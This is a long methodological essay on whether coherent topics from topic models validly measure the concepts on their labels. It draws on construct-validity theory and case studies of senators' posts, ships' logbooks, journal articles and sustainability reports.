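Convergent validity requires a second measure, and the two might agree because they share an error. If both the topic model and the people who code posts count every mention of "women's health" as health care, they will agree on posts about abortion and both be wrong by the researcher's definition. Researchers also need to know how much agreement to expect. Adcock and Collier note that if a new indicator is supposed to capture something existing indicators miss, a very high correlation with them is a bad sign.

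Discriminant evidence can show that a plausible indicator of one concept measures a different concept. Some scholars had used voter turnout to measure democracy. The sociologist Kenneth Bollen argued that turnout instead measures political participation, and supported this by showing that it correlated weakly with the other proposed measures of democracy.

Predictive validity is easiest to test against a trustworthy record. (Strictly, psychologists call it predictive validity if the record comes later than the test, and concurrent validity if the two are from about the same time.) Survey researchers, for example, can check official voting records to see whether people who said they voted actually did. No such record exists for how much attention a senator gives to health care. Sponsoring health bills is related to that attention, but a senator may sponsor many bills and hardly ever post about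 them.

### Cronbach and Meehl's network

Psychologists faced the same lack of a trustworthy record when they tried to measure personality. In the early 1950s, a committee of the American Psychological Association set out to specify what test developers should investigate before publishing a test. Two of its members, Cronbach and Meehl, explained the committee's main innovation in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955), which is still the usual starting point. A construct, in their sense, is an assumed attribute of people, such as anxiety, that test performance is supposed to reflect.

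They imagine a test for "compulsive rigidity" to show the problem with checking a test against an accepted standard. The obvious standard is a psychiatrist's rating, but the psychiatrist may have rated an easy-going patient as rigid mainly because the patient leaned over to straighten a blotter on the desk. In that case, the rating is no better than the test. People who hand-code senators' posts may be more careful than this, but their codes are also measurements and can be wrong.

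Cronbach and Meehl propose checking a test against many expectations instead of a single standard. In one of their examples, scores on a test correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when a psychologist tells them they have failed an exam. The test might measure proneness to anxiety, or it might measure academic ambition, since ambitious students would hate to fail. Further studies find that the scores correlate at 0.45 with how tense the students seem to their fraternity brothers, and at 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale. The scores have almost no correlation with social class or career aims, which makes ambition an unlikely explanation. Anxiety fits all of these results, provided that the current theory of anxiety predicts them.

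Cronbach and Meehl call the set of laws that connect a construct to other constructs and to things people can observe a "nomological network". The laws may be rough and statistical, but at least some of them have to involve observations. A small network for attention to health care might include these expectations:

- Senators on the committee that handles health legislation score higher on average.
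- Scores go up in the weeks before a vote on a major health bill.
- Senators who post more about health care also issue more press releases about it.
- Scores don't go up after a hurricane, when senators write that they care about the victims.

The last expectation is meant to rule out a rival explanation, that the topic picks up caring language in general. Confirming this expectation would add more support than another correlation with press releases, because Cronbach and Meehl give more weight to predictions about very different things. It is hard to think of a wrong interpretation under which all of these predictions would be correct.

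A failed prediction is harder to interpret. If committee members don't score higher, the topic may not measure attention to health care, but it's also possible that members of a committee don't post more about its subject, or that the researcher used an out-of-date list of members. Cronbach and Meehl insist that anyone who responds by changing the theory or the test must check the new version on fresh data. It can also be a warning sign if the scores separate committee members from everyone else perfectly. The scores would then probably be measuring something about committee membership, since some other senators surely care about health care too.

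Researchers can sometimes put rough limits on a test's validity. The square of a correlation is the share of the variation in one variable that a straight-line relationship with the other can account for. Cronbach and Meehl imagine a test of creativity, where creativity is by definition independent of knowledge. If the test correlates at 0.40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge, at least 0.40² = 16% of its reliable variation has nothing to do with creativity, so creativity accounts for at most 84%. If the test also correlates at 0.60 with performance on a puzzle that requires creativity, that suggests creativity accounts for at least 0.60² = 36%. This lower limit is tentative because the test and the puzzle might share something other than creativity. The range is wide, but it is more informative than calling the test valid.

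The method can become circular. If a researcher accepts a topic as a measure of health care partly because women score higher on it, the researcher can't then report that women pay more attention to health care. Adcock and Collier say that any later test must use different hypotheses. They also admit that political science often lacks hypotheses solid enough to check a measure against, but suggest that a tentative hypothesis can still help in choosing between two measures. For example, the theory that democracies rarely fight each other has strong support when researchers grade countries on a scale of democracy, but no statistically significant support when they divide countries into democracies and non-democracies. The two measures correlate strongly, so a test of convergent validity would have missed this difference.

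Psychologists cite the idea of a network far more often than they use it. Schimmack writes in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that few psychologists quantify construct validity this way, so the validity of many popular measures is unknown.

### Validity of an interpretation or of a test

Later theorists disagreed about what can be valid. *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (Messick, 1995) applies the term to the meaning someone gives to test scores and the actions they take because of them, not to the test itself. Messick describes two main ways an interpretation can go wrong. The test may be too narrow and leave out part of the construct, or so broad that something irrelevant affects the scores, as when a test of subject knowledge uses such difficult language that poor readers fail. Both can happen at once. For example, a topic may miss posts about veterans' hospitals and pick up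 posts about abortion law.

Kane (2013), in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores*, develops this approach by treating an interpretation as an argument with several steps, each of which needs support. For the health care topic, the steps might be:

1. The topic's proportion in a post reflects how much of the post is about health care.
2. The average over a senator's posts reflects the senator's public attention to health care.
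3. Differences between the averages for men and women reflect differences in their priorities as legislators.

A researcher could have good evidence for the first two steps but none for the third, perhaps because staff write the posts and choose subjects they expect to be popular. On this account, the topic's validity depends on its use, so it may be valid for describing what senators post but not for explaining what they want.

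Messick also counts the social consequences of using a test as part of the case for or against an interpretation. Suppose a newspaper ranks senators by their scores and one of them loses votes over a low rank. The lost votes count against the measure if the rank is low because the topic missed posts about veterans' hospitals, but not if the senator really does ignore health care. The framework of Jacobs and Wallach includes consequential validity as a separate component, whereas Messick warned against treating it as a separate type of validity.

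Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004) reject most of this in *The Concept of Validity*. They define a test as valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the test's results. A thermometer is valid because temperature exists and changes in it make the mercury expand or contract. They argue that correlations with other things are useful only as clues to validity, and that researchers should study the process that leads from the attribute to the score.

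The first condition requires something for the topic to measure that exists apart from the topic itself. A senator's attention to health care seems a reasonable candidate, since senators decide what to post about. It would be harder to defend a topic that mixes appropriations, ribbon-cuttings and university grants under a name the researcher invented. The second condition requires a causal story. The senator takes more interest in health care, so the senator's office writes more posts about it, words like "medicare" occur more often, and the model assigns the topic a larger proportion. The researcher could test part of this story by adding sentences about Medicare to some posts and checking that the proportion rises by a suitable amount. If adding sentences about abortion law raises it just as much, the scores have a second cause, and the researcher can't tell which cause explains a difference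 between two senators.

Both accounts of validity face serious objections. *The End of Construct Validity* uses the example of phlogiston, a substance that chemists once believed burning things gave off. If validity is the strength of the evidence for an interpretation, then measures of phlogiston were valid until chemists refuted the theory. That seems absurd, because they never measured anything. The causal definition, however, requires people to establish that an attribute exists, which may be very hard for abstract attributes. Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, makes this objection about reasoning in language models, and prefers Cronbach and Meehl's network because it gives a construct a definite meaning without a claim about what exists inside the model. Freiesleben also mentions proposals to combine the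 accounts by using networks to define a construct, arguments to justify particular uses, and causal explanations where they are available.

The phlogiston objection is convincing as a point about the word "validity", because a badly labelled topic doesn't measure health care even before anyone finds the mistake. But researchers can't directly observe whether a topic is valid. They have only evidence, and Kane's steps are a good way to find out which evidence is missing. The two sides differ less in practice than their argument suggests, since Messick, too, thought that studying the processes behind people's responses was possibly the most illuminating evidence.

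### Reliability, prediction and coherence

A measure is reliable if repeated measurements agree. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (2022) explains that researchers may compare results from different occasions, human judges or versions of a question. They might refit a topic model from a different random starting point and see whether the senators' scores change. If the scores barely change but the topic always mixes health care with abortion, the measure is reliable but still wrong.

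Because posts are short, a topic's proportion in a single post might easily be off by 0.2. If these errors are random and independent, they mostly cancel out over 400 posts, leaving a typical error of about 0.2 ÷ √400 = 0.01 in the senator's average. Adcock and Collier report that some methodologists would call the single-post scores valid because they are correct on average, while others say that no score with so much random error can be valid. Averaging more posts would not reduce a consistent error. If every score were 0.05 too high, the senator's average would also be 0.05 too high.

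Stability isn't always desirable. Attention to a topic should change with events, so a health care score that stayed the same through a pandemic would be suspicious.

Scores can predict an outcome accurately without measuring the intended concept, but the two are easy to confuse because predictive validity is one kind of evidence for validity. Suppose the health care scores predict how senators vote on a health bill with 95% accuracy. Democrats may use the word "affordable" more often, after the Affordable Care Act, so that the scores mainly reflect a senator's party. That needn't matter to someone who only wants to forecast the vote. Cronbach and Meehl similarly note that an employer who gives applicants a test with wooden blocks doesn't care whether workers can handle blocks, so long as the test predicts something useful. But a forecast that works because of party is no evidence that the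 scores measure attention to health care. A perfect measure of attention might also predict votes badly, since senators on both sides of a bill may talk about it constantly.

A more coherent topic can be a less valid measure of a concept, even when its label is roughly right. For example, one topic might have the top words "hospital", "doctor", "nurse", "patient" and "clinic", and another "hospital", "insurance", "prescription", "veterans" and "premiums". The first is more coherent, and an intruder would stand out in it. But it probably misses most posts about what medical care costs, and the researcher's definition explicitly included how people pay for it. Psychological questionnaires have a similar problem. The more alike the questions are, the more consistent the answers, but Cronbach and Meehl warn that this internal consistency may lower validity. Whether it does depends on how broad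 the concept is, and researchers can't learn that from the questions or a topic's top words alone.

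## Why a coherent topic may not measure the concept on its label

Readers may all recognise health care in a topic's top words while the topic's proportions measure something else. Political scientists, linguists and historians have given various reasons to expect this, and together they make an argument with five premises:

1. Fitting a topic model does not justify any interpretation of its topics.
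2. The top words are a small and unrepresentative part of a topic.
3. Several labels can fit the same top words.
4. One topic can mean different things in different groups or periods.
5. Preprocessing, random starts and the number of topics change the result.

Recognising a subject in a topic's top words does not establish that the topic measures attention to that subject. Even if most topics were good measures, the top words alone would not show which ones were.

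### Model fitting does not justify the interpretation

Labels play no part in fitting a topic model, so a researcher could rename a topic from "health care" to "weather" without changing the fit. Ying and colleagues add that the model's assumptions are made for convenience and researchers don't have to believe them. Researchers therefore need to check a topic after fitting before they can be confident that it measures the concept on its label.

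This may seem too strict, because Blei noted that almost any collection yields interpretable topics, which is unlikely to be a coincidence. People who write about health care need words like "hospital" and "insurance", so a method that groups words that occur together will often find subjects.

But words can also occur together because a particular author or organisation tends to use them. Gillings and Jaworska (2025), in *How humans and machines identify discourse topics*, fitted ten topics to the sustainability reports of ten companies. One topic has the top words "arla", "dairy", "farming", "food", "milk", "consumers", "waste", "carbon", "owners" and "sweden". Arla is a dairy company, and its report was one of the ten, so this topic may be little more than the vocabulary of that report. Half of the ten topics have a company's name among their top words. If someone used the Arla topic to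 measure attention to farming, Arla would get a higher score just for mentioning its own name. Ten topics is a lot for ten documents, and the effect is probably weaker in larger collections, but authors and organisations still have their own habits of wording there.

The general success of topic models is therefore a reason to expect that a topic relates to some subject, but it doesn't show which subject or how closely the topic's proportions follow it. Researchers usually can't rely on a particular model's past record either. Ying and colleagues contrast topic models with NOMINATE, a method that infers legislators' ideology from their votes. Political scientists validated NOMINATE extensively before it came into wide use, and have since used it in thousands of studies. Most topic models appear in a single article, by researchers who fit the model, check it and draw conclusions from it on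 their own.

### The top words are a small and unrepresentative part of a topic

It is hard to look at thousands of words at once and see whether they belong together. The historian Benjamin Schmidt fitted a topic model to places instead, so that he could plot a whole topic on a map. *Words Alone* (Schmidt 2012) used several thousand American ships' logbooks that the naval officer Matthew Maury had collected in the nineteenth century. Each voyage was a document, and each day contributed one "word", the ship's position to a tenth of a degree, so two days docked in Boston produced the same word twice. Schmidt fitted LDA to the resulting 11,000 documents, which contained about 600,000 words, just as he would have done with text.

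With nine topics, the maps looked all right at first glance. The model had even separated the routes to and from the east coast of the United States, which follow different winds. Schmidt then marked the ten most common positions in each topic with red dots. These correspond to the top ten words of a topic that a reader would normally see.

In one topic, seven of the ten red dots were on the shipping route between the east coast and England. Schmidt writes that he might have labelled this topic "transatlantic shipping" if he had seen only the top ten. But the full map showed another large cluster in the Pacific, where whaling ships sailed from Hawaii. None of the ten dots was in these whaling grounds. A third cluster, around the Cape Verde islands off Africa, was probably connected with whaling too. Anyone who used this topic's proportions to measure transatlantic trade would have counted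 whalers in the Pacific.

The red dots were misleading for other topics too. One topic seemed to be about the Gulf of Mexico but stretched from New York to Rio de Janeiro. Another covered the whole voyage home from Calcutta and Bombay, though nearly all its dots were in the Straits of Malacca.

A likely explanation is that merchant ships pass through the same places repeatedly, while whalers spread out across the ocean. Something similar can happen with words. Suppose half of a topic's probability belongs to insurance and half to reproductive rights. Ten insurance words have a probability of 3% each, and rarer insurance words share the remaining 20%. The vocabulary for reproductive rights is more varied, with 500 words at 0.1% each. The top ten words will then all be about insurance, and readers would easily spot an intruder among them. Yet about half of the words that the model assigns to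 this topic come from passages about reproductive rights.

Readers may also ignore top words that don't fit the label. The linguist Shadrova, in *Topic models do not model topics*, imagines a topic with nine top words about the news media, such as "journalist" and "broadcast", and a tenth that is "cat". Most people would disregard "cat" and label the topic "media". If the next few words are "food", "bed" and "dog", the proportion of "media" in a document will include passages about feeding pets, because the calculation also uses the words that don't fit.

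Ships' logs aren't a good basis for estimating what share of textual topics are mixtures. They were modeled as positions rather than language, and Schmidt himself calls the test extreme and expects topic models to do better on text. He used settings designed for books, and nine topics was probably too few. When he fitted 25 topics, six of them each roughly matched a major whaling ground. Schmidt does report that researchers in information retrieval often come across such mixtures, which they call chimeras. The names from Haiti in the "Education" topic are a milder case. More importantly, the top ten places looked just as convincing for the mixed topic as they would have for a pure one.

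### Several labels fit the same top words

Ying and colleagues fitted 100 topics to 163,642 Facebook posts by United States senators. One of them was the ambiguous topic about healthcare or reproductive rights. Three researchers labelled the topics after reading the word lists and 50 representative posts for each topic. Research assistants labelled the same topics from the word lists alone, which included words that are distinctive of a topic as well as its most probable ones. These are some of the results:

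| Label from words and 50 posts | Label from words alone |
|---|---|
| Healthcare/Reproductive Rights | Planned Parenthood |
| Obamacare/Tax Policy | Healthcare |
| Drug Abuse | Prescription Medicine |
| Student Loan/Debt | Economy |
| Military Sexual Assault | Military Affairs |

Planned Parenthood runs clinics that provide contraception and abortion, so the assistants had noticed one half of the mixed topic. They gave the label "Healthcare" to a different topic, which was mostly about a health law and taxes. A researcher who wanted to measure attention to health care would have picked different topics depending on which column of labels they saw. Another person saw both labels in random order, along with the words and posts, and preferred the one in the left column for 19 of the 20 topics tested. These topics were relatively easy because the team had chosen ones that all its members found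 coherent and labelled similarly.

Gillings and Hardie (2022), in *The interpretation of topic models for scholarly analysis*, tested "eyeballing", their term for the usual way of labelling topics by looking quickly over the top words. They fitted two topic models to the same collection, one with very common words such as "the" and "of" and one without, and labelled the topics both by eyeballing and by closely reading a sample of the texts. Eyeballing gave incomplete or incorrect labels, and the labels depended considerably on how much the labeller already knew about the subject.

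Shadrova reports that in this comparison, which used news articles, the two methods agreed on only one of twenty topics, "wind farm development in Scotland". One topic was "community" according to its top words but "terrorism" according to the close reading. Another was "farming and agriculture" according to one method and "environmentally-friendly shopping" according to the other. A less serious mismatch was between "wildlife" and "endangered or extinct wildlife". Either label might do for someone comparing coverage of animals with coverage of politics, but only the narrower one would be right in a study of conservation.

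Still, people who see the same top words often choose similar labels, so the labels can't be completely arbitrary. But in Gillings and Jaworska's study, the labellers who also saw the words in context agreed least. Two people labelled the ten topics from the sustainability reports using only the top words, as did two older language models, ChatGPT 4 and Claude 3.5. Two other people also looked at up to 100 lines of text containing each top word. Gillings and Jaworska scored each pair of labels from 1 (almost the same) to 3 (quite different). The average was 1.3 for the language models, 1.7 for the people who saw only the words and 2.2 for the people who saw them in context.

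The labellers with the most evidence about the words agreed least. This is a very small study, and part of the disagreement may come from its design, because the lines they read included uses of a word that the model had assigned to other topics. But people could also agree more when they know less, because they make the same guess from the same ambiguous list. Gillings and Jaworska point out that such agreement shows reliability, not validity. Even the two people who saw only words sometimes disagreed completely. For example, one labelled the Arla topic "Carbon reduction" and the other "Impact of Swedish dairy farming".

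A more effective answer for someone who wants to use topics as measures is to read the documents, as Grimmer did, since the top words are not enough. Which documents the researcher reads also matters. Suppose ten posts have a topic proportion of 0.9 and 1,000 posts of the same length have a proportion of 0.05. The ten posts contribute 10 × 0.9 = 9 posts' worth of the topic, while the others contribute 1,000 × 0.05 = 50. Someone who read only the ten posts with the highest proportions would miss all the posts that contribute about 85% of the total.

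### One topic can mean different things in different groups or periods

Differences between groups can disappear inside a mixed topic. Suppose women in the Senate give 10% of their posts to reproductive rights and 20% to health insurance, while men give 2% and 28%. A topic model merges the two subjects:

| Share of posts | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Reproductive rights | 10% | 2% |
| Health insurance | 20% | 28% |
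| Merged topic | 30% | 30% |

If the researcher defined health care to include both subjects in the topic, it is correct to report that women and men give it equal attention. If the researcher meant only reproductive rights, the measure hides a fivefold difference, since they make up a third of the women's score but only a fifteenth of the men's. The top words can't show this difference because the topic has one list for everybody.

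The merged topic can also make two groups appear to differ in how much they discuss insurance when they don't. If men gave 20% of their posts to insurance instead of 28%, they would discuss it as much as women do, but their topic score would be 22% against the women's 30%. A researcher who had labelled the topic "health insurance" would wrongly conclude that women talk about insurance more.

Schmidt found a comparable problem over time. He fitted 125 topics to the 3,500 longest articles he could get from *PMLA*, a journal of literary scholarship. LDA gives each topic the same word probabilities in every year, but the program also records the topic assigned to each word occurrence, so Schmidt could check which words a topic contained in different periods. He split each topic's word occurrences into an earlier and a later half and ranked the words in each half separately.

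One topic's top words were "grant", "state", "twain", "language", "foreign", "bs" and "teachers", and it might have been about education in the United States in the late nineteenth century. Before 1959, its top words were "grant", "state", "bs", "ba", "teachers" and "language", which suggest land-grant universities. After 1959, they were "twain", "language", "mark", "clemens" and "foreign", which suggest Mark Twain (born Samuel Clemens). The degrees "bs" and "ba" fell from third and fourth place to 115th and 570th. Schmidt suggests that the word "grant" may have helped to join the two subjects, since the program ignored capital letters and Twain helped to publish President Ulysses Grant's autobiography. A chart of the topic's share of the journal over time would have combined two unrelated subjects in a single line.

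Schmidt deliberately picked one of the worst examples from about 70 topics in English, and he had not tuned the model. The changes were milder in twelve topics he drew at random, but one of these, about Italy, still relied heavily on the British Museum before 1924 and on Dante and Petrarch afterwards.

However, new vocabulary doesn't always mean a new subject. Senators discussed different health bills in 2009 and 2017, and a topic that covered both could be a good measure of attention to health care in both years. Similarly, in Adcock and Collier's example of political participation, party membership in one country and campaign work in another may be signs of the same thing. A difference in top words between periods or groups is therefore a reason to read some of the documents and decide whether the concept has stayed the same. Researchers who look only at the overall list of top words won't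 see this difference.

Some topic models allow topics to change or take dates into account, but they rely on assumptions about how change happens. For example, Topics over Time, which Schmidt discusses, assumes that each topic's popularity follows a particular family of smooth curves. Interest in elections doesn't fit these curves because it rises and falls every few years. The model may therefore split or lose a topic about elections, which is a problem for researchers studying how attention changes.

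### Preprocessing, random starts and the number of topics change the result

Before fitting a topic model, researchers may remove common words, rare words, numbers or punctuation from the text. They may also reduce words to their stems, so that "insured" and "insuring" count as the same word. Seven such yes-or-no decisions would give 2⁷ = 128 versions of a single collection. Denny and Spirling (2018), in *Text Preprocessing For Unsupervised Learning*, showed that these decisions can profoundly affect the results of models that political scientists use.

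Denny and Spirling also argue that researchers have little to guide them in deciding how to prepare texts. Theories of politics are usually too vague to settle, for example, whether researchers should remove rare words. Advice from supervised learning, where researchers train a program on documents with known categories, may not carry over to topic models, which have no known answers to compare with. Denny and Spirling therefore provide a procedure that estimates how sensitive the findings from a particular collection are likely to be to these decisions. With Gillings and Hardie's two models, the single decision to remove common words drastically changed the outcome of the analysis.

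The results can also vary when the text stays the same, because the fitting starts from a random point and has settings that the researcher must choose. In *Are Neural Topic Models Broken?*, Hoyle, Goel and colleagues (2022) measured this variation for LDA and four neural topic models. They used two datasets, 14,000 Wikipedia articles and 32,000 summaries of bills in Congress, and fitted 25, 50, 100 and 200 topics to each. For each dataset and number of topics, they ran every model ten times with different, randomly chosen settings. They then matched the topics from each pair of runs one to one to minimize the total distance between them. The distance between two topics is 0 if their ranked word lists are identical and 1 if the lists share no words, and differences near the top of the lists count most.

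LDA was much more stable than the neural models, with an average distance between 0.22 and 0.41, compared with 0.38 to 0.84 for the others. For a topic about hurricanes, even the LDA run that differed most from the starting example shared nine of its ten top words. The neural model D-VAE also found a topic about storms each time, but its top words changed from "tropical", "storm" and "hurricane" in one run to words like "dvorak", "southwestward" and "dissipation" in another. When Hoyle and colleagues fixed the settings at good values and changed only the random start, the neural models became more stable, but LDA was still more stable in most cases.

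Hoyle and colleagues also report a result that matters more to social scientists. They ranked the documents by their proportion of each topic and compared these rankings between runs, and even LDA had average distances of 0.62 to 0.80. Two runs can therefore produce topics with very similar top words but rank different documents highest. These figures may overstate the problem for a senator's average score, since many documents may have nearly the same proportion and small changes can reorder them. But they are a good reason to check that a finding holds in another run, even if the top words look the same.

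Small changes to the collection may also matter. Shadrova reports that Wendel and colleagues found massive changes when they added ten texts to a collection of more than 3,000 decisions by Germany's Federal Constitutional Court.

This variation doesn't prove that a measure is invalid, because two topic models may divide the same posts differently and both describe them correctly. With 20 topics, a model might merge reproductive rights and insurance, and women and men in the Senate might both score 30% on the combined topic. With 40 topics, it might separate the two, and women might score 10% on reproductive rights while men score 2%.

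A researcher's expectations can affect which version of a topic model they choose. Someone who expects no difference between women and men may be satisfied with 20 topics, while someone who expects a difference keeps trying other versions until a difference appears. Ying and colleagues warn that this freedom to choose can lead researchers toward confirming their own theory without noticing. If the result holds across many reasonable versions, the concern is largely resolved. If it doesn't, the researcher has to explain why one version fits the concept better than the others.

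Combining runs may also help. Hoyle and colleagues grouped similar topics from ten runs and averaged them, and in 97% of their comparisons the combined model matched human categories better than the median run. But a stable topic can still have the wrong label. For example, if women's health clinics and insurance always appear in the same posts, every run may merge them into one topic.

### Do topic models model topics?

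Shadrova goes further than the five premises and claims that topic models don't model topics at all, if a topic means a theme or subject in the scholarly sense. She argues that scholars construct themes using their knowledge of the context and the questions they want to answer, rather than extracting them from the words alone, while a topic model has access only to word counts. In the sentence "The King died and then the Queen died", a literary scholar may find the theme of grief, although no word for grief appears, and a social scientist may say that the sentence is about royalty.

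The labels given to a model's topics can miss a main subject that people find by reading the texts. Gillings and Jaworska had two people read all ten sustainability reports in full and list the main subjects. Both listed diversity, but none of the people or language models that labelled the fitted topics did. The readers may have thought diversity was important even though the reports didn't mention it very often. Word counts are a poor way to measure a concept that depends on what a text implies or on how much something matters.

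Other parts of Shadrova's case are weaker. She points out that "There was a medical doctor on the plane" and "There was a doctor of philosophy on the plane" have nearly the same words but different themes. This is true of single sentences, but a whole article about a medical emergency would contain many words that an article about a philosopher would not. LDA fits topics that make the observed words probable, but Shadrova describes it as making topics as distinct from each other as possible, and objects that linguistics gives no reason to think distinct groups of words are themes. Her more general point, that a statistical pattern need not be a theme, doesn't depend on this description, and is essentially the premise that fitting doesn't justify interpretation.

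Shadrova further argues that nobody can validate a topic model properly because there are too many alternatives. Five possible numbers of topics and 10,000 possible starting words would give 50,000 models, so a researcher who compared 50 of them would leave 99.9% unexamined. This would be a serious problem for showing that a model is the best possible description of a collection. But a researcher who wants to measure attention to health care only needs to show that one topic measures it. If that topic's proportions agree with careful human coding of a random sample of posts, it doesn't matter how many other models the researcher could have fitted.

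If topic models didn't capture subjects at all, their document groupings should match human categories no better than chance. Hoyle and colleagues tested this by assigning each document to the topic that made up the largest share of it. They then checked, for every pair of documents, whether the model and the human categories agreed on putting the two together or apart. The resulting score, the adjusted Rand index, averages 0 for chance agreement and equals 1 for a perfect match.

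LDA with 50 topics scored 0.34 on the bills, which people had sorted into 114 categories. With 100 topics, it scored 0.37 on the Wikipedia articles, which had 279 categories. A perfect score was impossible because there were fewer topics than categories. The scores are clearly better than chance but too low to justify simply substituting the topics for the human categories. Because each score describes a whole model, it doesn't show which topics would be good measures.

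So Shadrova's title is right if it means that nothing in the method guarantees that topics correspond to subjects, but too strong if it means that they never do. She acknowledges that researchers could validate topics conceptually by combining them with other methods and human ratings, though she expects this to take far more work than most studies put in.

### Coherent topics and valid measures

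The evidence is stronger for some combinations of coherence and validity than for others. The clearest cases are coherent topics with the wrong label, such as Doogan and Buntine's "Gun control" topic and Schmidt's "transatlantic shipping" topic, which is made up of places instead of words.

Grimmer's study offers some evidence that coherent topics can also be valid. Ying and colleagues note that he showed senators talk more about the issues of the committees they chair, which one would expect if his labels are right. This result supports the measure as a whole but does not test each topic separately.

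Tested examples of incoherent topics are harder to find because researchers tend to discard these topics. The *New York Times* topic about real estate may be a good measure despite its low intrusion score, but nobody compared its proportions with human coding of the articles. The topic that joined land-grant universities to Mark Twain is a reasonable example of one that is neither coherent nor valid, because its top words were hard to summarise and "education" stopped fitting it after 1959.

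| | Valid for the concept on its label | Not valid for the concept on its label |
|---|---|---|
| Coherent | Partly tested: Grimmer's topics for the issues of Senate committees | Tested: "Gun control" in Australian tweets; "transatlantic shipping" in ships' logs |
| Not coherent | Not tested: the real-estate topic is a plausible candidate | Tested informally: the "grant", "state", "twain" topic, if labelled "education" |

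## Methods for checking that a topic measures a concept

Political scientists adopted topic models knowing they would have to check the results. Justin Grimmer and Brandon Stewart's *Text as Data* (2013) made "validate, validate, validate" a principle for all automated analysis of political texts. If a program sorts documents into predefined categories, the researcher can show that it reproduces careful hand coding. A topic model has no predefined categories, so Grimmer and Stewart ask for several kinds of evidence that together make the model's measures as convincing as those of a program trained on hand-coded documents.

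According to Ying and colleagues, researchers in early studies usually fitted several models, looked at the word lists and read documents with a high proportion of each topic. They then checked whether the topics responded to outside events, agreed with other measures and behaved as theory predicted. Later researchers added standard tasks for paid coders and ways to compare topic proportions with people's judgments of individual documents. Some of these methods test validity much more directly than others.

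### Close reading

The obvious way to check a topic's label is to read the topic's documents. Grimmer read ten press releases per topic, a practice he took from Quinn and colleagues. The four he describes for the topic he labelled "Energy policy" concern a bill to make ethanol available at more fuel pumps, a senator's speech to a coalition of governors interested in ethanol, an investigation into oil companies that discouraged the sale of alternative fuels, and a bill to expand renewable fuels. Grimmer notes that the releases are about biofuel in particular. A narrower label might have been better, because people will expect a topic called "Energy policy" to include coal and nuclear power as well.

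Reading only ten of a topic's documents can miss a large problem, though. If a fifth of the documents were about something else, a random sample of ten would include none of them with a probability of 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. With a sample of 50, the probability would be about one in 70,000. This calculation only applies to random samples, and researchers often read the documents with the highest proportions of the topic instead, which are the most likely to fit the label.

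A researcher who reads only one topic's documents will also miss relevant documents that the model assigned to other topics. In the model that Ying and colleagues fitted to senators' Facebook posts, one topic is labeled "Veterans Affairs/Veterans Healthcare". A researcher whose definition of health care includes veterans' hospitals would miss these posts if they read only the "Healthcare/Reproductive Rights" topic.

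### Outside events and expected patterns

Grimmer also borrowed a check from Quinn and colleagues that compares the daily number of documents in a topic with the dates of relevant events. Senators issued the most press releases in the immigration topic on the two days in 2007 when the Senate voted on whether to end debate on an immigration bill. Releases in a topic about the Attorney General increased sharply around a no-confidence vote in Alberto Gonzales, and again when he resigned. A topic for ceremonial releases peaked on national holidays and after the death of a senator.

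A topic with a completely wrong label would be unlikely to peak on these days. But a topic that mixed immigration with trade, for example, would also peak on them if some of its releases were about the bill. A peak is therefore evidence that the topic covers its intended subject, though it may cover other subjects too.

To check differences between senators, Grimmer started from the expectation that committee leaders talk more about their committee's business. He matched committees with relevant topics to form 47 pairs, and for each pair compared the committee's chair and most senior minority member with the other 98 senators. The leaders gave the topic more attention in 40 of the pairs. For instance, the two leaders of the Homeland Security committee each devoted almost ten percentage points more of their press releases to homeland security than the average for other senators.

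Geographical patterns were also as expected. Wyoming's two senators devoted an average of 18% of their releases to public land, and Colorado's devoted 14.3%. Senators from the Gulf Coast wrote more about disasters, and senators from states with many farms per resident wrote more about agriculture.

Grimmer's last check uses behaviour outside the texts. In March 2008, the Senate rejected a one-year ban on earmarks, which direct federal money to particular local projects. Senators who often announce such money have a reason to protect earmarks. Senators were less likely to vote for the ban the more of their press releases fell under 13 topics about appropriations, even after Grimmer controlled for their general voting records.

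The earmark vote supports the 13 topics as a group but doesn't test each label. Grimmer labelled one of the topics as appropriations for health care, but its ten most distinctive stems include "patient", "medicar" and "doctor", and none of the ten refers to grants or appropriations. If the press releases in this topic were about health policy in general, the other 12 topics could still predict the vote. Someone who wanted to measure attention to health care would need to know whether these releases were about health policy in general or only about appropriations.

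Agreement with a trustworthy second measure would be more direct evidence, if one existed. Other researchers had measured senators' priorities from newspaper coverage or by asking their staff. Grimmer argues that coverage also reflects what newspapers choose to print, and that staff's recollections of their senator's priorities may be biased. If a topic model disagreed with either measure, it would be hard to tell which was wrong.

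Occasionally a researcher knows the right answer and can check a model against it. Frank Lautenberg and Robert Menendez, both senators from New Jersey, each issued the same text as a joint release about toxic waste. When Grimmer fitted a separate model to each senator's releases, one model put the release in a group about regulation and the other put it in a group about economic growth. Comparing the senators using these two models would have shown a difference where there was none, so Grimmer fitted one model to all the senators' releases.

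Ying and colleagues describe checks designed for a particular study as the gold standard, but they admit that these checks are laborious and that each researcher has to invent new ones.

### Word-set intrusion

Ying and colleagues wanted a check that a researcher could run in an afternoon and report in a few numbers. They started from the original intrusion tasks, in which people look for a word or a topic that doesn't belong. To see how well such tasks work, they needed some models that they already knew to be bad. They fitted five structural topic models, a relative of LDA that can use information about each document, to the senators' Facebook posts:

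- Model 1 had 10 topics, and the researchers stopped it after a single round of fitting.
- Models 2, 3 and 4 had 10, 50 and 100 topics, fitted in the normal way.
- Model 5 had 500 topics, almost certainly too many for such short documents.

Model 1 is harder to detect than one might expect because the program starts from such good initial values that even this unfinished model looks reasonable at first glance.

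The original tasks were often too difficult for the coders, so Ying and colleagues designed a new one. A coder sees four sets of four words and has to pick the set that doesn't belong. Three of the sets come from the 20 most probable words of one topic, and the fourth comes from another topic. In one example, three of the sets contain words like "nominee", "judge" and "jury", and the fourth is "serve", "veterans", "overseas", "fight". A coder might be puzzled to see "citizens" with only three words about courts, but the twelve words in the three sets make the subject much clearer.

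The coders were trained workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. For each model and type of task, they completed 500 tasks, then repeated them to check that the results were stable. The two rounds never differed significantly. Each round cost between $25 and $60.

The unfinished model scored lowest on all three types of task, and the 500-topic model scored lower than the 100-topic model on each. On the new task, coders found the odd set nearly 85% of the time for the 100-topic model, compared with the 25% expected from guessing.

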